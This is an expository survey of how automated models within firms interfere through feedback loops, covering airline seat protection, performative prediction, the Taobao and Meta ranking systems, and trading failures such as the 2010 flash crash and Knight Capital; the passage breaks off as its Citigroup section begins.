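Suppose the airline in the example starts by protecting only 10 seats. It sells 90 cheap tickets, 45 of them to flexible customers, which leaves 15 flexible customers for 10 seats. The forecasting model counts 10 full-fare sales, so the airline keeps protecting 10 seats and revenue stays at $12,000. If the model also counted the five customers whom the airline turned away, the number of protected seats would rise to 15, then 17.5, and on towards 20. It would stop there because the other flexible customers would still be recorded as buyers of cheap tickets. Revenue would rise to $14,000, which is $4,000 less than under the best policy.

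Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, give a way to estimate demand from customers who found no seat. If 50 full-fare seats sell out, their method treats this as evidence that demand was at least 50, not exactly 50. It then picks the distribution with maximum entropy, which is roughly the one that assumes least beyond such facts. They proved that the number of seats protected for higher fares then converges to the best level, provided that demand for each fare doesn't depend on what else is on sale. They also sketch an extension for customers who buy the full fare when the cheap one runs out. To use the method, the airline must know whether a sold-out flight turned anyone away. Otherwise, the protection level can settle one seat too low unless the airline experiments with slightly different levels.

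van Ryzin and McGill, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, avoid the forecast altogether. Their algorithm raises protection when the full-fare seats sell out and lowers it otherwise, and they proved that it too converges to the best level under the standard assumptions. With the flexible customers above, it would also stop at 20.

To get past 20, the airline has to log what it offered. On the first flight, 80 customers arrived after the cheap fare closed, and 40 of them paid $300. If the airline had recorded every visit and the fares on display, it could infer that half of its 120 customers would pay $300. This costs more than keeping sales records, because the airline has to store visits that end without a purchase and separate serious customers from people who are just looking. The inference also depends on the two kinds of customer arriving evenly mixed. If business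 travelers book late, the people who see only the full fare are not typical of all customers.

The airline could solve that problem by closing the cheap fare on a few randomly chosen flights and comparing the revenue. On this route, each of those flights would earn $18,000. On a route where only 20 of the 120 customers would pay $300, each test flight would earn $6,000, compared with $10,800 under the best policy. The original loop would have reached that policy anyway, by settling at four protected seats. Forecasts match sales equally well on both routes, so the airline can't use forecast accuracy to tell which kind of route it has.

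A low-cost carrier in the Asia-Pacific region has used randomized data in this way. It charges separate fees for nine groups of seats, and raising the fee for one group can lead passengers to choose a seat in another group or not choose one. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) describes a model that sets all nine fees together. The training data came from the carrier's earlier experiment with random prices, and the carrier then tested the new fees in a 23-week randomized trial across 48 markets. In such trials, models that train on data from both the treatment and control groups can blur the difference between them.

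### Predictions that change what they predict

The airline's forecast alters the very sales that it predicts. Since 2020, researchers have studied such cases under the name performative prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set out its two main definitions. Write θ for a model's settings and 𝒟(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average error on the latest data:

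θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes error on 𝒟(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error, with each model tested on the data it would itself produce. A model can meet either condition without the other. The airline's forecast of 20 full-fare sales meets both because its error is zero. The airline still earns $4,000 less than it could because the forecasting model's error measure doesn't include revenue.

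Retraining reaches 20 because the feedback is weak. If protection is one seat too high, the next forecast is only half a seat too high, so the gap halves each time. Earlier theorems that Farina and Perdomo summarize make this general. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1,

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly moving the data affects the training calculation, and γ how firmly the data pin down the best settings. When ρ is above 1, there may be no single stable model, or finding one may be computationally intractable.

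Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate without ever settling. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it puts the chance above a half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but otherwise they all take it and it jams. A model retrained only on the latest day's data predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that a model trained on the entire history instead settles near a half. They also prove more generally that, however people react, a firm can get stability by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable learning algorithm produces. But two similar customers may then get different predictions, and stability here only means that no single fixed model would have fit the resulting data better, so the firm could still be losing money.

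In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proposes another way of controlling strong feedback: regularization, a penalty on large predictions during training. The example is a video platform that predicts watch time and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video would get two minutes of viewing on quality alone, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5. Starting from zero, the retrained predictions go to 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, and keep growing. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, they go to 1 and 1.75 minutes and eventually settle at 4.

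The penalty makes the predictions wrong by design, since viewers will actually watch for eight minutes. The error doesn't affect the ranking if the feedback is equally strong for every video. But a better video might earn three minutes by quality alone and gain only half a minute for each predicted minute. Its prediction would then settle at two minutes, and the platform would rank it below the worse video.

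All these results need only one learning model. The airline's allocation model fits the same theory because it follows a fixed formula, so it counts mathematically as part of how the world responds.

### Two models that retrain

When several models are learning, the data each one gets depends on what all the others do. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) defines a performatively stable equilibrium as a set of models in which each one best fits the data that the whole set produces. Models can reach this equilibrium through repeated retraining. It generally differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which each model is also chosen to account for its own effect on the data. Neither equilibrium is necessarily good for the group as a whole, as the lamp example showed, and the paper leaves open how the two compare with the best joint result. Its examples are rival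 map apps, universities and ride-hailing platforms, but the mathematics is the same if one firm owns all the models.

Feedback that is harmless when either of two models runs alone can be unstable when both run together. Suppose one Calder model forecasts lamp sales to decide how many to stock and display, and another forecasts the same sales to decide how much to advertise. If either forecast is one lamp too high, Calder displays or advertises the lamp more, and actual sales rise by 0.6 lamps. Both models retrain every week on the latest sales.

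Suppose the stock forecast starts 10 lamps too high. If the advertising forecast stays fixed at the right level, the error shrinks to 6, then 3.6, and soon vanishes. Testing the advertising model alone would give the same result. If both models retrain, they both learn from sales that are 6 too high. Both new forecasts then raise sales, so the next week's sales are 7.2 too high and the following week's are 8.64 too high. The error grows by 20% a week until the advertising money or the customers run out, while each team sees sales rising to meet its forecast.

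*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general test for this. It uses a table, the reflexivity matrix Γ, in which each entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how far a change in model *j* can move the next version of model *i*. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which these influences together can multiply a disturbance in each round over the long run. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium. For Calder's two models, every entry is 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2.

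The test improves on the condition that Narang and colleagues used, which combines all the influences into one total. For example, suppose four models form a ring and each affects only the next one, with a strength of 0.8. In a simple case that Mahrous and Di Pietro analyze, the older condition gives 1.6, which is too high to guarantee that the models will settle, but the spectral radius is 0.8, so they will. A spectral radius above 1 is a sign of risk, but it does not mean the models will fail to settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that some systems above 1 do badly under any retraining rule that uses only each model's own information. Others may still settle, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction.

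To fill in the matrix, a firm would have to vary one model at a time and measure how the others change when they retrain. The matrix for Uber's 5,000 models would have 25 million entries, although most would presumably be zero. With Hardt's shortcut, an engineer can calculate a single model's feedback strength from three successive versions. In the video example, the predictions rose by 3 and then by 4.5, so the feedback strength is 4.5 divided by 3, or 1.5. But the calculation works only if nothing else changes between versions, so another team's retraining would make the result unreliable.

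Updating models more slowly can help keep them stable. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studied several learners that all predict the same outcome. Cautious learners could reach a stable and optimal result, but when they updated too aggressively, their predictions could become unstable and even chaotic. But models updated slowly take longer to adjust to real changes, such as a new competitor. A single firm has the authority to set the pace for all its teams, or to make them retrain at different times while it measures the effects.

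### Recommenders and generated text

Recommenders, which choose the products or videos each customer sees, are especially prone to training on their own effects because people can click only on what the site shows them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated several kinds of recommender that learned from such clicks. In the simulations, training on these clicks made users' behavior more alike without a matching gain in benefit to them, and it increased the recommenders' influence over which items people consumed.

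*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for such simulations, isolates the effect of the feedback loop by comparing a recommender trained once with another retrained repeatedly. The simulated users know only roughly how much they would like each item and pay attention to its place in the list. These simulations are old, and each involved only one recommender, but they show that a single model is enough to cause this kind of harm.

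As at the airline, records of what each user saw help because they distinguish items that people ignored from items they never had a chance to choose. Showing some items at random gives neglected ones that chance, but makes some recommendations worse.

A single decision can start several feedback loops at once. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a loan, which can change the borrower's ability to repay, their credit score, the lender's training data and the kinds of people who apply next. If separate models handle marketing, approval and credit limits, each may learn from different effects of the same loan. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, so passing a test before launch is weak evidence that a model won't cause them.

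Models inside a firm can also learn from text that the firm's other models wrote. At Calder, one team's agent might write product descriptions, and another team might train its search model on them. There is little evidence about this inside single firms. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examined the equivalent loop between organizations. Each organization starts with public data and its own private data, and later trains on text that everyone's models have put online. One organization's models can then benefit from another's private data even though nobody shared it, and they could pick up the other's mistakes in the same way.

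Repeated training on generated text can make a model lose the rarer parts of what it learned, but according to the research that Hardt reviews, fresh or accumulated real data can keep the process stable. At Calder, that would mean labeling every description with its origin and continuing to pay people to write some of them. Calder would have to add the labels from the start, because it may be impossible to tell later which descriptions a model wrote.

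## What happens when several recommenders and rankers serve the same customers?

Models can interfere with each other even when they don't retrain on each other's data. On a shopping site, a customer may pass within minutes from one ranker (a model that puts products, posts or ads in order) to another. The products the first ranker puts at the top affect what the customer might still buy through the second. The clearest published measurement of this effect comes from Taobao in 2018, when ranking models were much simpler than they are now.

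### Two search engines at Taobao

Feng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Collaborate*, studied Taobao's main search, which covers the whole site, and its in-shop search, which covers one shop's products. More than 100 million customers a day used main search, and more than 50 million used in-shop search. In Taobao's logs, 25.46% of shopping behavior involved a switch from main search to in-shop search, and 9.12% involved a switch back. A shopper might find a dress in main search, look through the rest of that shop, and return to main search if the shop's selection was too small.

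Both engines scored a product by adding up a few weighted features, such as its average rating or its shop's popularity. Main search had seven weights and in-shop search had three. Engineers set the weights by hand in the older system. The newer one gave each search its own learned model, which chose weights to suit the customer and trained only on that search's clicks and purchases. The researchers added a third system that trained both rankers together. They tested the combinations live on 3% of users for seven days and compared the value of sales with that under the hand-set system.

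| Main search | In-shop search | Main sales | In-shop sales | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | Set by hand | +5.02% | −1.17% | +3.09% |
| Set by hand | Learned alone | +0.03% | +2.05% | +0.66% |
| Learned alone | Learned alone | +5.00% | +0.87% | +3.72% |
| Learned jointly | Learned jointly | +5.43% | +2.57% | +4.54% |

The first row matters most because the in-shop ranker's sales were lower on all seven days even though nobody had changed it. An in-shop team that watched only its own figures would have looked for a fault in its model and found none.

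The percentages imply that main search brought in about 69% of the combined sales, so the in-shop loss canceled only about a tenth of main search's gain. The separately trained pair also beat the old system easily, and Taobao was right to prefer it to hand-set weights, but joint training gained a further 0.82 percentage points. The paper gives no margins of error, but joint training's worst day (4.43%) was better than the separate pair's best (3.91%), so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

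There was also almost no interaction in the sense used for Calder's heaters. The two models' separate improvements add up to 3.75%, and using both models together produced a 3.72% improvement. Learned main search lowered in-shop search sales by about 1.2 points whichever ranker the shops used. This steady spillover from one team's model onto another team's sales is easier to find than a true interaction because it shows up when only one model changes.

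### One critic for two rankers

Feng and colleagues explain the problem with two snack sellers on a long beach. Each seller can reach more customers by moving towards the middle, so both end up side by side there, too far from people at the ends of the beach. Someone who owned both stalls would spread them out.

They judge both rankers as that owner would. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When a customer searches, the ranker for that search, called an actor, receives 52 numbers describing the customer, the products they have clicked and the type of query. It also receives a message of ten numbers, which another network computes from what has happened so far in both searches. The actor then chooses the weights that the site uses to rank the products. The reward is the product's price if the customer buys it, 1 if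 they click, −1 if they do neither, and −5 if they leave the page without buying.

A single critic, which is a model that estimates future reward, serves both actors. It learns to make its estimates satisfy

value now = reward now + 0.9 × value at the next step,

and the next step may be in the other search. Suppose a customer clicks on a dress in main search, enters the shop and buys a coat there for 500 yuan. Main search gets credit for 1 + 0.9 × 500 = 451. If it were judged only on its own page, it would get credit for a click. Each actor adjusts its weights in whatever direction the critic values more highly, and the site repeats the process with fresh data. Since only training needs the critic, customers still meet two separate rankers.

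With joint training, main search still gave the most weight to predicted click rate. But shop popularity, a weak feature in the separately trained ranker, became the second most important. Products from popular shops draw people into those shops, where they can buy something else through in-shop search. In one example based on the logs, a young woman who had clicked on expensive skirts searched for "dress". The jointly trained ranker listed more expensive dresses from more branded shops, although fewer people had bought them.

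It isn't clear which part of the method produced the gains. Joint training gave the rankers a common goal and messages about what the customer had done in the other search. It also changed the learning method from predicting clicks and purchases to planning for later rewards. The researchers didn't test the common goal and the messages separately. They attribute the larger in-shop gain to the messages, because far more traffic flows from main search to the shops than back. The new weight on shop popularity looks more like an effect of the common goal. But main search's own sales also rose, so helping the shops doesn't seem to have reduced them on average.

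A firm that wanted to copy Taobao would need to know this, because sharing a customer's recent history is mostly an engineering job, while adopting a common goal may require a team to accept a worse score on the measure its managers watch.

### Ads and notifications

Feng and colleagues also report that a higher click rate in Taobao's product search lowered the click rate on its search ads, though they give no figures. Engineers at Meta have studied a similar conflict on a large short-video feed. A typical page there has 20 items, five of them ads. An ad can change how people respond to the videos after it, so ranking ads and videos separately doesn't necessarily produce the best page. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills the page one position at a time and rescores the remaining items to account for those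 already placed.

In a randomized test against an existing ranker, watch time rose by 0.058% and the "realization metric", which seems to reflect the value of the ads, rose by 0.104%. The number of visits didn't measurably change. The model's own estimates were much higher, at 22.2% more ad value than the original order with 2.6% fewer ads. But those estimates came from the same model that chose the pages, so the randomized test is a better guide. Even the test doesn't measure the full harm from separate ranking, because the existing ranker may already have resolved much of the conflict.

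Notifications can compete with the feed they advertise. A model that sends whichever notifications people are most likely to click will favor stories they would have found in the feed anyway. The notification team's click rate looks excellent, but some of those clicks are taken from the feed. Meta (2022) described how Instagram switched to estimating how much each notification changes a person's activity. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

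Short tests can give the wrong sign for such effects. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's data scientists, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Their usage fell at first, then gradually recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than before. A team that stopped the experiment after two weeks would have concluded that more notifications were better.

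Notifications can also help the feed. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) reported that better timing raised visits to the notification page by 6.19% and visits with real activity in the feed by 1.78%. The test lasted one week, which was too short to detect the kind of slow change that Facebook saw. Meta (2025) reported that penalizing repetitive notifications on Instagram significantly cut their daily number and raised the click rate.

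### When a safety rule meets a ranker

Starting in 2017, Facebook's feed ranker counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. If its systems judged a post harmful, Facebook could demote it by halving its score. According to internal documents that the Washington Post obtained and Nieman Lab (2021) summarized, some posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could still rank at the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

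If only reactions and likes counted, a post with 100 angry reactions would score 500, and a demotion would cut that to 250. A harmless post with 100 likes would still rank below it, with a score of 100. The halving rule may have worked well on ordinary scores, but how much it protected users depended on how widely another part of the system spread the scores. This is an interaction in the strict sense, and one of the two interacting parts was a plain rule rather than a learned model.

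Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that user activity didn't fall. So at least on this point, the company had gained nothing from the conflict.

A less clear case also involves Meta, which has models that estimate whether an advertiser is committing fraud. Citing internal documents, Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty (the story is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page). This left suspicious ads in circulation, and the ad-personalization system, which tried to match each user's interests, steered them towards the people most likely to respond. People who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them.

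Managers chose that threshold, however, so the result wasn't only an accidental interaction between two models. According to one document, the team vetting advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta told Reuters that this wasn't a hard limit, that the documents gave a selective view, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

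Meta also used prices to influence the ranking. Suspected fraudsters below the ban threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, which made their ads less competitive. Meta would then sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Meta said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta linked pricing and ranking deliberately. It is much harder to find published measurements of accidental links, in which a recommender and a pricing model counteract each other, as at Calder.

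### Replacing many models with one

Merging separate rankers is one possible way to stop them from interfering with each other. Several companies moved toward merging theirs in 2025 and 2026, mostly to save computing power and to let each product learn from the others' data.

*MTMD* (2025) describes a single model that replaced nine others for early-stage ad ranking on the image-sharing site Pinterest, covering the home feed, search and the page of related images. In a live test, click rates rose and the cost per click fell in all three places, by 3.62% and 2.95% respectively on the home feed.

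Meta has gone further. Large ad systems have traditionally used a separate model for every combination of product and objective, which can mean thousands of models. In *Meta Lattice*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted these combinations into groups and trained one model for each group. Across the ad models involved, revenue-driving measures rose by 10% and a measure of ad quality by 11.5%, with 20% less computing capacity. These gains are very large for a mature ad business, but the engineers attribute only 36% of the revenue gain to the grouping and the rest to accompanying improvements in data, model design and training.

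Luo and colleagues also show how a merger can go wrong. They combined two models that predicted ad clicks in different parts of Meta's apps. Simply pooling the data improved predictions in one place by 0.36% and made them 0.15% worse in the other. At Meta's scale, the engineers consider even 0.01% significant. They then added a penalty to the training,

penalty = 1 − correlation between predicted and actual results across both places,

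which discourages the model from treating them as unrelated problems. Both sets of predictions now beat the separate models, by 0.46% and 0.13%. An average over the two places would have hidden the original loss, since the gain was larger. Meta doesn't merge everything, either. It keeps quick signals such as clicks apart from slow ones such as purchases, and gives conflicting products some weights of their own.

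Merging models also doesn't automatically merge their goals. Meta's models share what they learn about people but still make a separate prediction for each task, and the ad system then combines those predictions with other factors. If that last step ignored how an ad affects the rest of the page, better predictions wouldn't fix the problem. Taobao instead kept two rankers and gave them one goal. Two other recent mergers can prevent conflicts between the stages of one service, but they don't reconcile search with the feed. *UniSearch* (2025) replaces the chain of models that successively narrow down search results, and *UniPinRec* (2026) combines finding candidates and ranking them at Pinterest. *SynerGen* (2025) proposes a single model for search and recommendation and notes that the two mostly remain separate.

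The disadvantages of merging models are less well documented than the benefits, as one would expect when the companies that merge them write the papers. One disadvantage is a shared point of failure. Suppose nine services each have their own model, and each model breaks down independently on one day in a hundred. At least one service fails on about 9% of days, but all nine almost never fail together. An equally reliable merged model breaks down on only 1% of days, but all nine services fail when it does. The average number of service failures is the same. Whether merging is worse depends on whether the firm can cope with nine failures at once, and on whether it maintains one model better than it maintained nine.

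Instagram's experience suggests that a failure in a merged model would be hard to handle, because that model is the main model for many services at once. Engineers can stop a faulty experiment and send its users back to the main model, but they can't just turn off the main model (Meta, 2025).

Instagram is also the best counterexample to the trend toward merging models. According to a talk at @Scale, it had roughly ten models on graphics processors at the start of 2023. By 2025 it had more than 1,000. Teams kept incomplete lists of their models, launches were slow, and bad predictions went unnoticed. Meta responded with a central register of every model's purpose and importance, automatic launches, and a common test of whether predictions were still accurate. Launches rose from a few a week to more than ten. This solved much of the management problem without merging the models. But the accuracy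 test checks each model's predictions separately, so it wouldn't have caught the loss at Taobao, where the in-shop ranker was working as well as ever.

A less obvious effect of merging models is that it slows change when one team wants something new, because that team has to show that the change doesn't hurt anybody else's service. YouTube's engineers built their small add-ons to avoid these delays in shared ranking models. For routine retraining, Meta is surely right that fewer models are easier to keep up to date.

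Harder diagnosis is probably the most underrated drawback of merging models. Feng and colleagues could trace the in-shop loss to main search because they could restore the old ranker in one place and leave the other unchanged. Engineers can't do this with one merged model, so they have to design substitutes, such as separate measurements for each service and versions trained without one service's data.

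A firm can keep some of these switches by merging gradually. *TGR* (2026) describes replacing a recommendation system one stage at a time. Each new model must match the old one's test results within the same limits on delay and computing power, and runs behind the existing safety and business-rule filters. Keeping the filters separate seems wise, since a fault in the ranker then doesn't also disable the check on it. But Facebook's demotions were separate too, and failed because nobody had adjusted them to the scores they were supposed to reduce.

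## What do failures inside automated trading firms show?

Trading firms can't keep their accidents private as easily as retailers, who seldom publish accounts of how their models went wrong together. Exchanges record when every order arrived, so investigators can work out what each program did and in what sequence. Regulators investigate large accidents and publish their findings when they penalize a firm. Most of the programs involved follow rules that people wrote rather than learning from data, so these cases are evidence about ordinary automation. The cases are also mostly disasters, so they show little about how often trading programs interfere with one another in small ways.

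### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" and traced its start to one large sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' joint report at length and also analyzes the trading records.

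At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company sold the contracts through a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

Trading volume can be high even when few buyers want to keep what they buy, so the rule was less cautious than it looked. A busy market can normally absorb a larger sale, but many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they absorbed the contracts for nine minutes and sold aggressively for the next three. They then traded contracts back and forth among themselves because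 few other buyers were left. Each of these trades added to the volume, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fund company's program sent more sell orders as volume rose.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of how strong this feedback loop could be. Let *B* be the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and let *k* be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, including the program's own sale. Then

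next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × this minute's sales).

Suppose *B* is 10,000 contracts a minute. If buyers keep what they buy, *k* is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, the program settles at nearly 2,000, and if each changes hands ten times, it settles at 9,000. When *k* is above about eleven, 0.09*k* is greater than 1 and sales grow every minute until something stops them. Calder's two forecasts of lamp sales passed the same kind of threshold when both retrained. The true value of *k* is unknown, but the program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

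By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause probably worked because it interrupted the rapid trading and gave slower buyers time to enter. But the prices of some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

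The crash didn't require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared it with the three days before and found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern didn't change as prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Some details are still in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company never sent orders that would execute at once, while other researchers found that about half of its orders did execute at once. If more of the orders waited for a buyer, the program pushed prices down less directly than the official account implies.

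The loop ran between firms, so the fund company had no authority over the high-frequency traders, and only the exchange could stop them all. But a single trading firm often runs several programs in the same market, and those can also pass contracts to one another.

### When a firm trades with itself

Suppose one program at a trading firm keeps standing offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the small difference between the two prices. Another program at the firm predicts that the price will rise and buys from whoever is selling at the lowest price. If that seller is the first program, the firm has unintentionally bought from itself, which is called a self-trade. The firm owns what it owned before, but other traders see a purchase.

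The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, found several cases in which self-trades made up over 5% of a security's trading in a day. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2014), FINRA expected firms to let this continue rather than pay to prevent it. Firms have little incentive to prevent self-trades because much of the harm falls on outsiders, who may mistake the trades for real interest in the security.

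Since August 25, 2014, FINRA has required firms to have procedures for reviewing their trading and preventing a "pattern or practice" of self-trades. This covers self-trades from one algorithm or trading desk, or from "related" ones. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the smallest unit that a firm's internal controls treat separately, because such algorithms usually have the same supervisors and may share information. A firm can challenge the presumption, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) suggests that the firm could point to information barriers, different managers, or other evidence that the algorithms operate independently.

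FINRA exempted unrelated strategies because their trades with each other can be genuine. One desk may buy a share because it expects the price to rise over the next month, while another sells the same share to offset a client's trade. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2013) records FINRA's explanation that separate desks can have different and sometimes competing objectives and deliberately don't interact before sending orders. Calder's pricing and marketing teams are in a similar position, although their separation wasn't deliberate.

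The SEC worried that the exemption would let firms keep reporting many misleading trades, since FINRA gave little guidance on what made algorithms unrelated. An anonymous commenter argued that regular self-trades were a predictable result of how firms chose to operate, so the firms should pay to stop them. Industry groups thought the rule was too strict. One said that sending every algorithm in a unit information about the others' orders would take "a substantial development effort", and others objected that firms draw the boundaries of these units for reasons unrelated to trading strategy. FINRA kept the presumption. It also refused to set a percentage below which self-trades would be acceptable, because firms could then trade with themselves freely up to the limit. The SEC approved the rule in May 2014, and the presumption and the exemption remain in FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions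 and Quotations*.

The rule gives firms a reason to keep their algorithms separate, because a firm can escape the duty by proving that its algorithms have different supervisors and don't communicate. Those are also the conditions in which models elsewhere interfere with each other unnoticed, and a misleading trade misleads outsiders just as much whoever supervised it. But making desks share their plans has drawbacks, including the risk that traders will exploit what they learn about clients. A better solution is to check orders at the exchange. Exchanges offer a tool that blocks trades between two orders from the same firm, and it works even if the programs that placed them share no information. Uber's central scheduler did a similar job for conflicting notifications. However, the exchange's tool is optional for many firms, and some don't use it.

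### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The price of US government debt rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, 2014, for no obvious reason. A joint study by staff from five government bodies, which the Treasury Department published in 2015 as *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, measured self-trading in ten-year notes and in futures contracts on them. The table gives self-trades as a share of all trading.

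| | Comparison days | October 15, all day | Prices rising, 9:33–9:39 | Prices falling, 9:39–9:45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year notes | 5.6% | 4.2% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Ten-year futures | 2.7% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

Self-trading in the notes was more than two and a half times its normal level for six minutes, but the daily figure was lower than usual, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed the increase.

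Most of it came from firms that trade with their own money, and a few of those firms accounted for a very large share during the twelve minutes. The investigators suggested that such firms may run several algorithms at once, with one posting offers and another trading when it detects certain conditions.

While prices rose, buyers started more trades than sellers did, which traders may read as a sign of demand. Self-trades made up almost a fifth of this imbalance in the ten-year note, or about $160 million, and about a third in the five-year note. Part of the apparent demand therefore came from trades that left a firm's holdings unchanged.

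These trades may have prompted other programs to buy, but the investigators could not establish whether they contributed to the price swing. The swing could also have caused the self-trades, since a sudden price move makes all of a firm's algorithms trade more, and so trade with one another more often. Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015) called this "a chicken and egg problem". It also reported that the trading firm Tower Research Capital had paid a $65,000 fine the year before for lacking measures to limit self-trades. Such a small fine gives a large firm little reason to spend much on prevention.

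### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Self-trades are usually a nuisance for the firm that makes them, but a hidden dependence between old and new code cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its router, a program that sends orders to exchanges, could split one customer order into many smaller ones. Until 2003 Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight then left the unused function on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. This did no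 harm for seven years because no orders activated Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. A "yes" flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

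The scheme opened on August 1. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges without counting what it had bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

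The disaster happened only because Knight moved the counter, reused the flag seven years later, and missed a server. Moving the counter would have been harmless if Power Peg had stayed dormant. Reusing the flag would probably have done far less damage with a working counter, because Power Peg would have stopped once it filled each order. The parts belonged to one router and had no competing objectives, so Knight is a good example of entanglement and hidden dependence, but weaker evidence of conflict between local objectives.

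From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to customer orders. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. The screen that staff used to watch the firm's positions didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

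Knight's engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to an earlier version is a standard repair, but incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Stopping the flagged orders or disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

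By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. The $12 million penalty was much smaller than the loss and came from the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets (SEC, 2013). In the SEC's view, a written requirement to double-check the installation could have prevented the event.

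Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's layers of checks

Citigroup's London trading company had many more checks than Knight's router. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, those checks stopped most of a trader's mistake but still let through $1.4 billion of unwanted sales. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the stages below.

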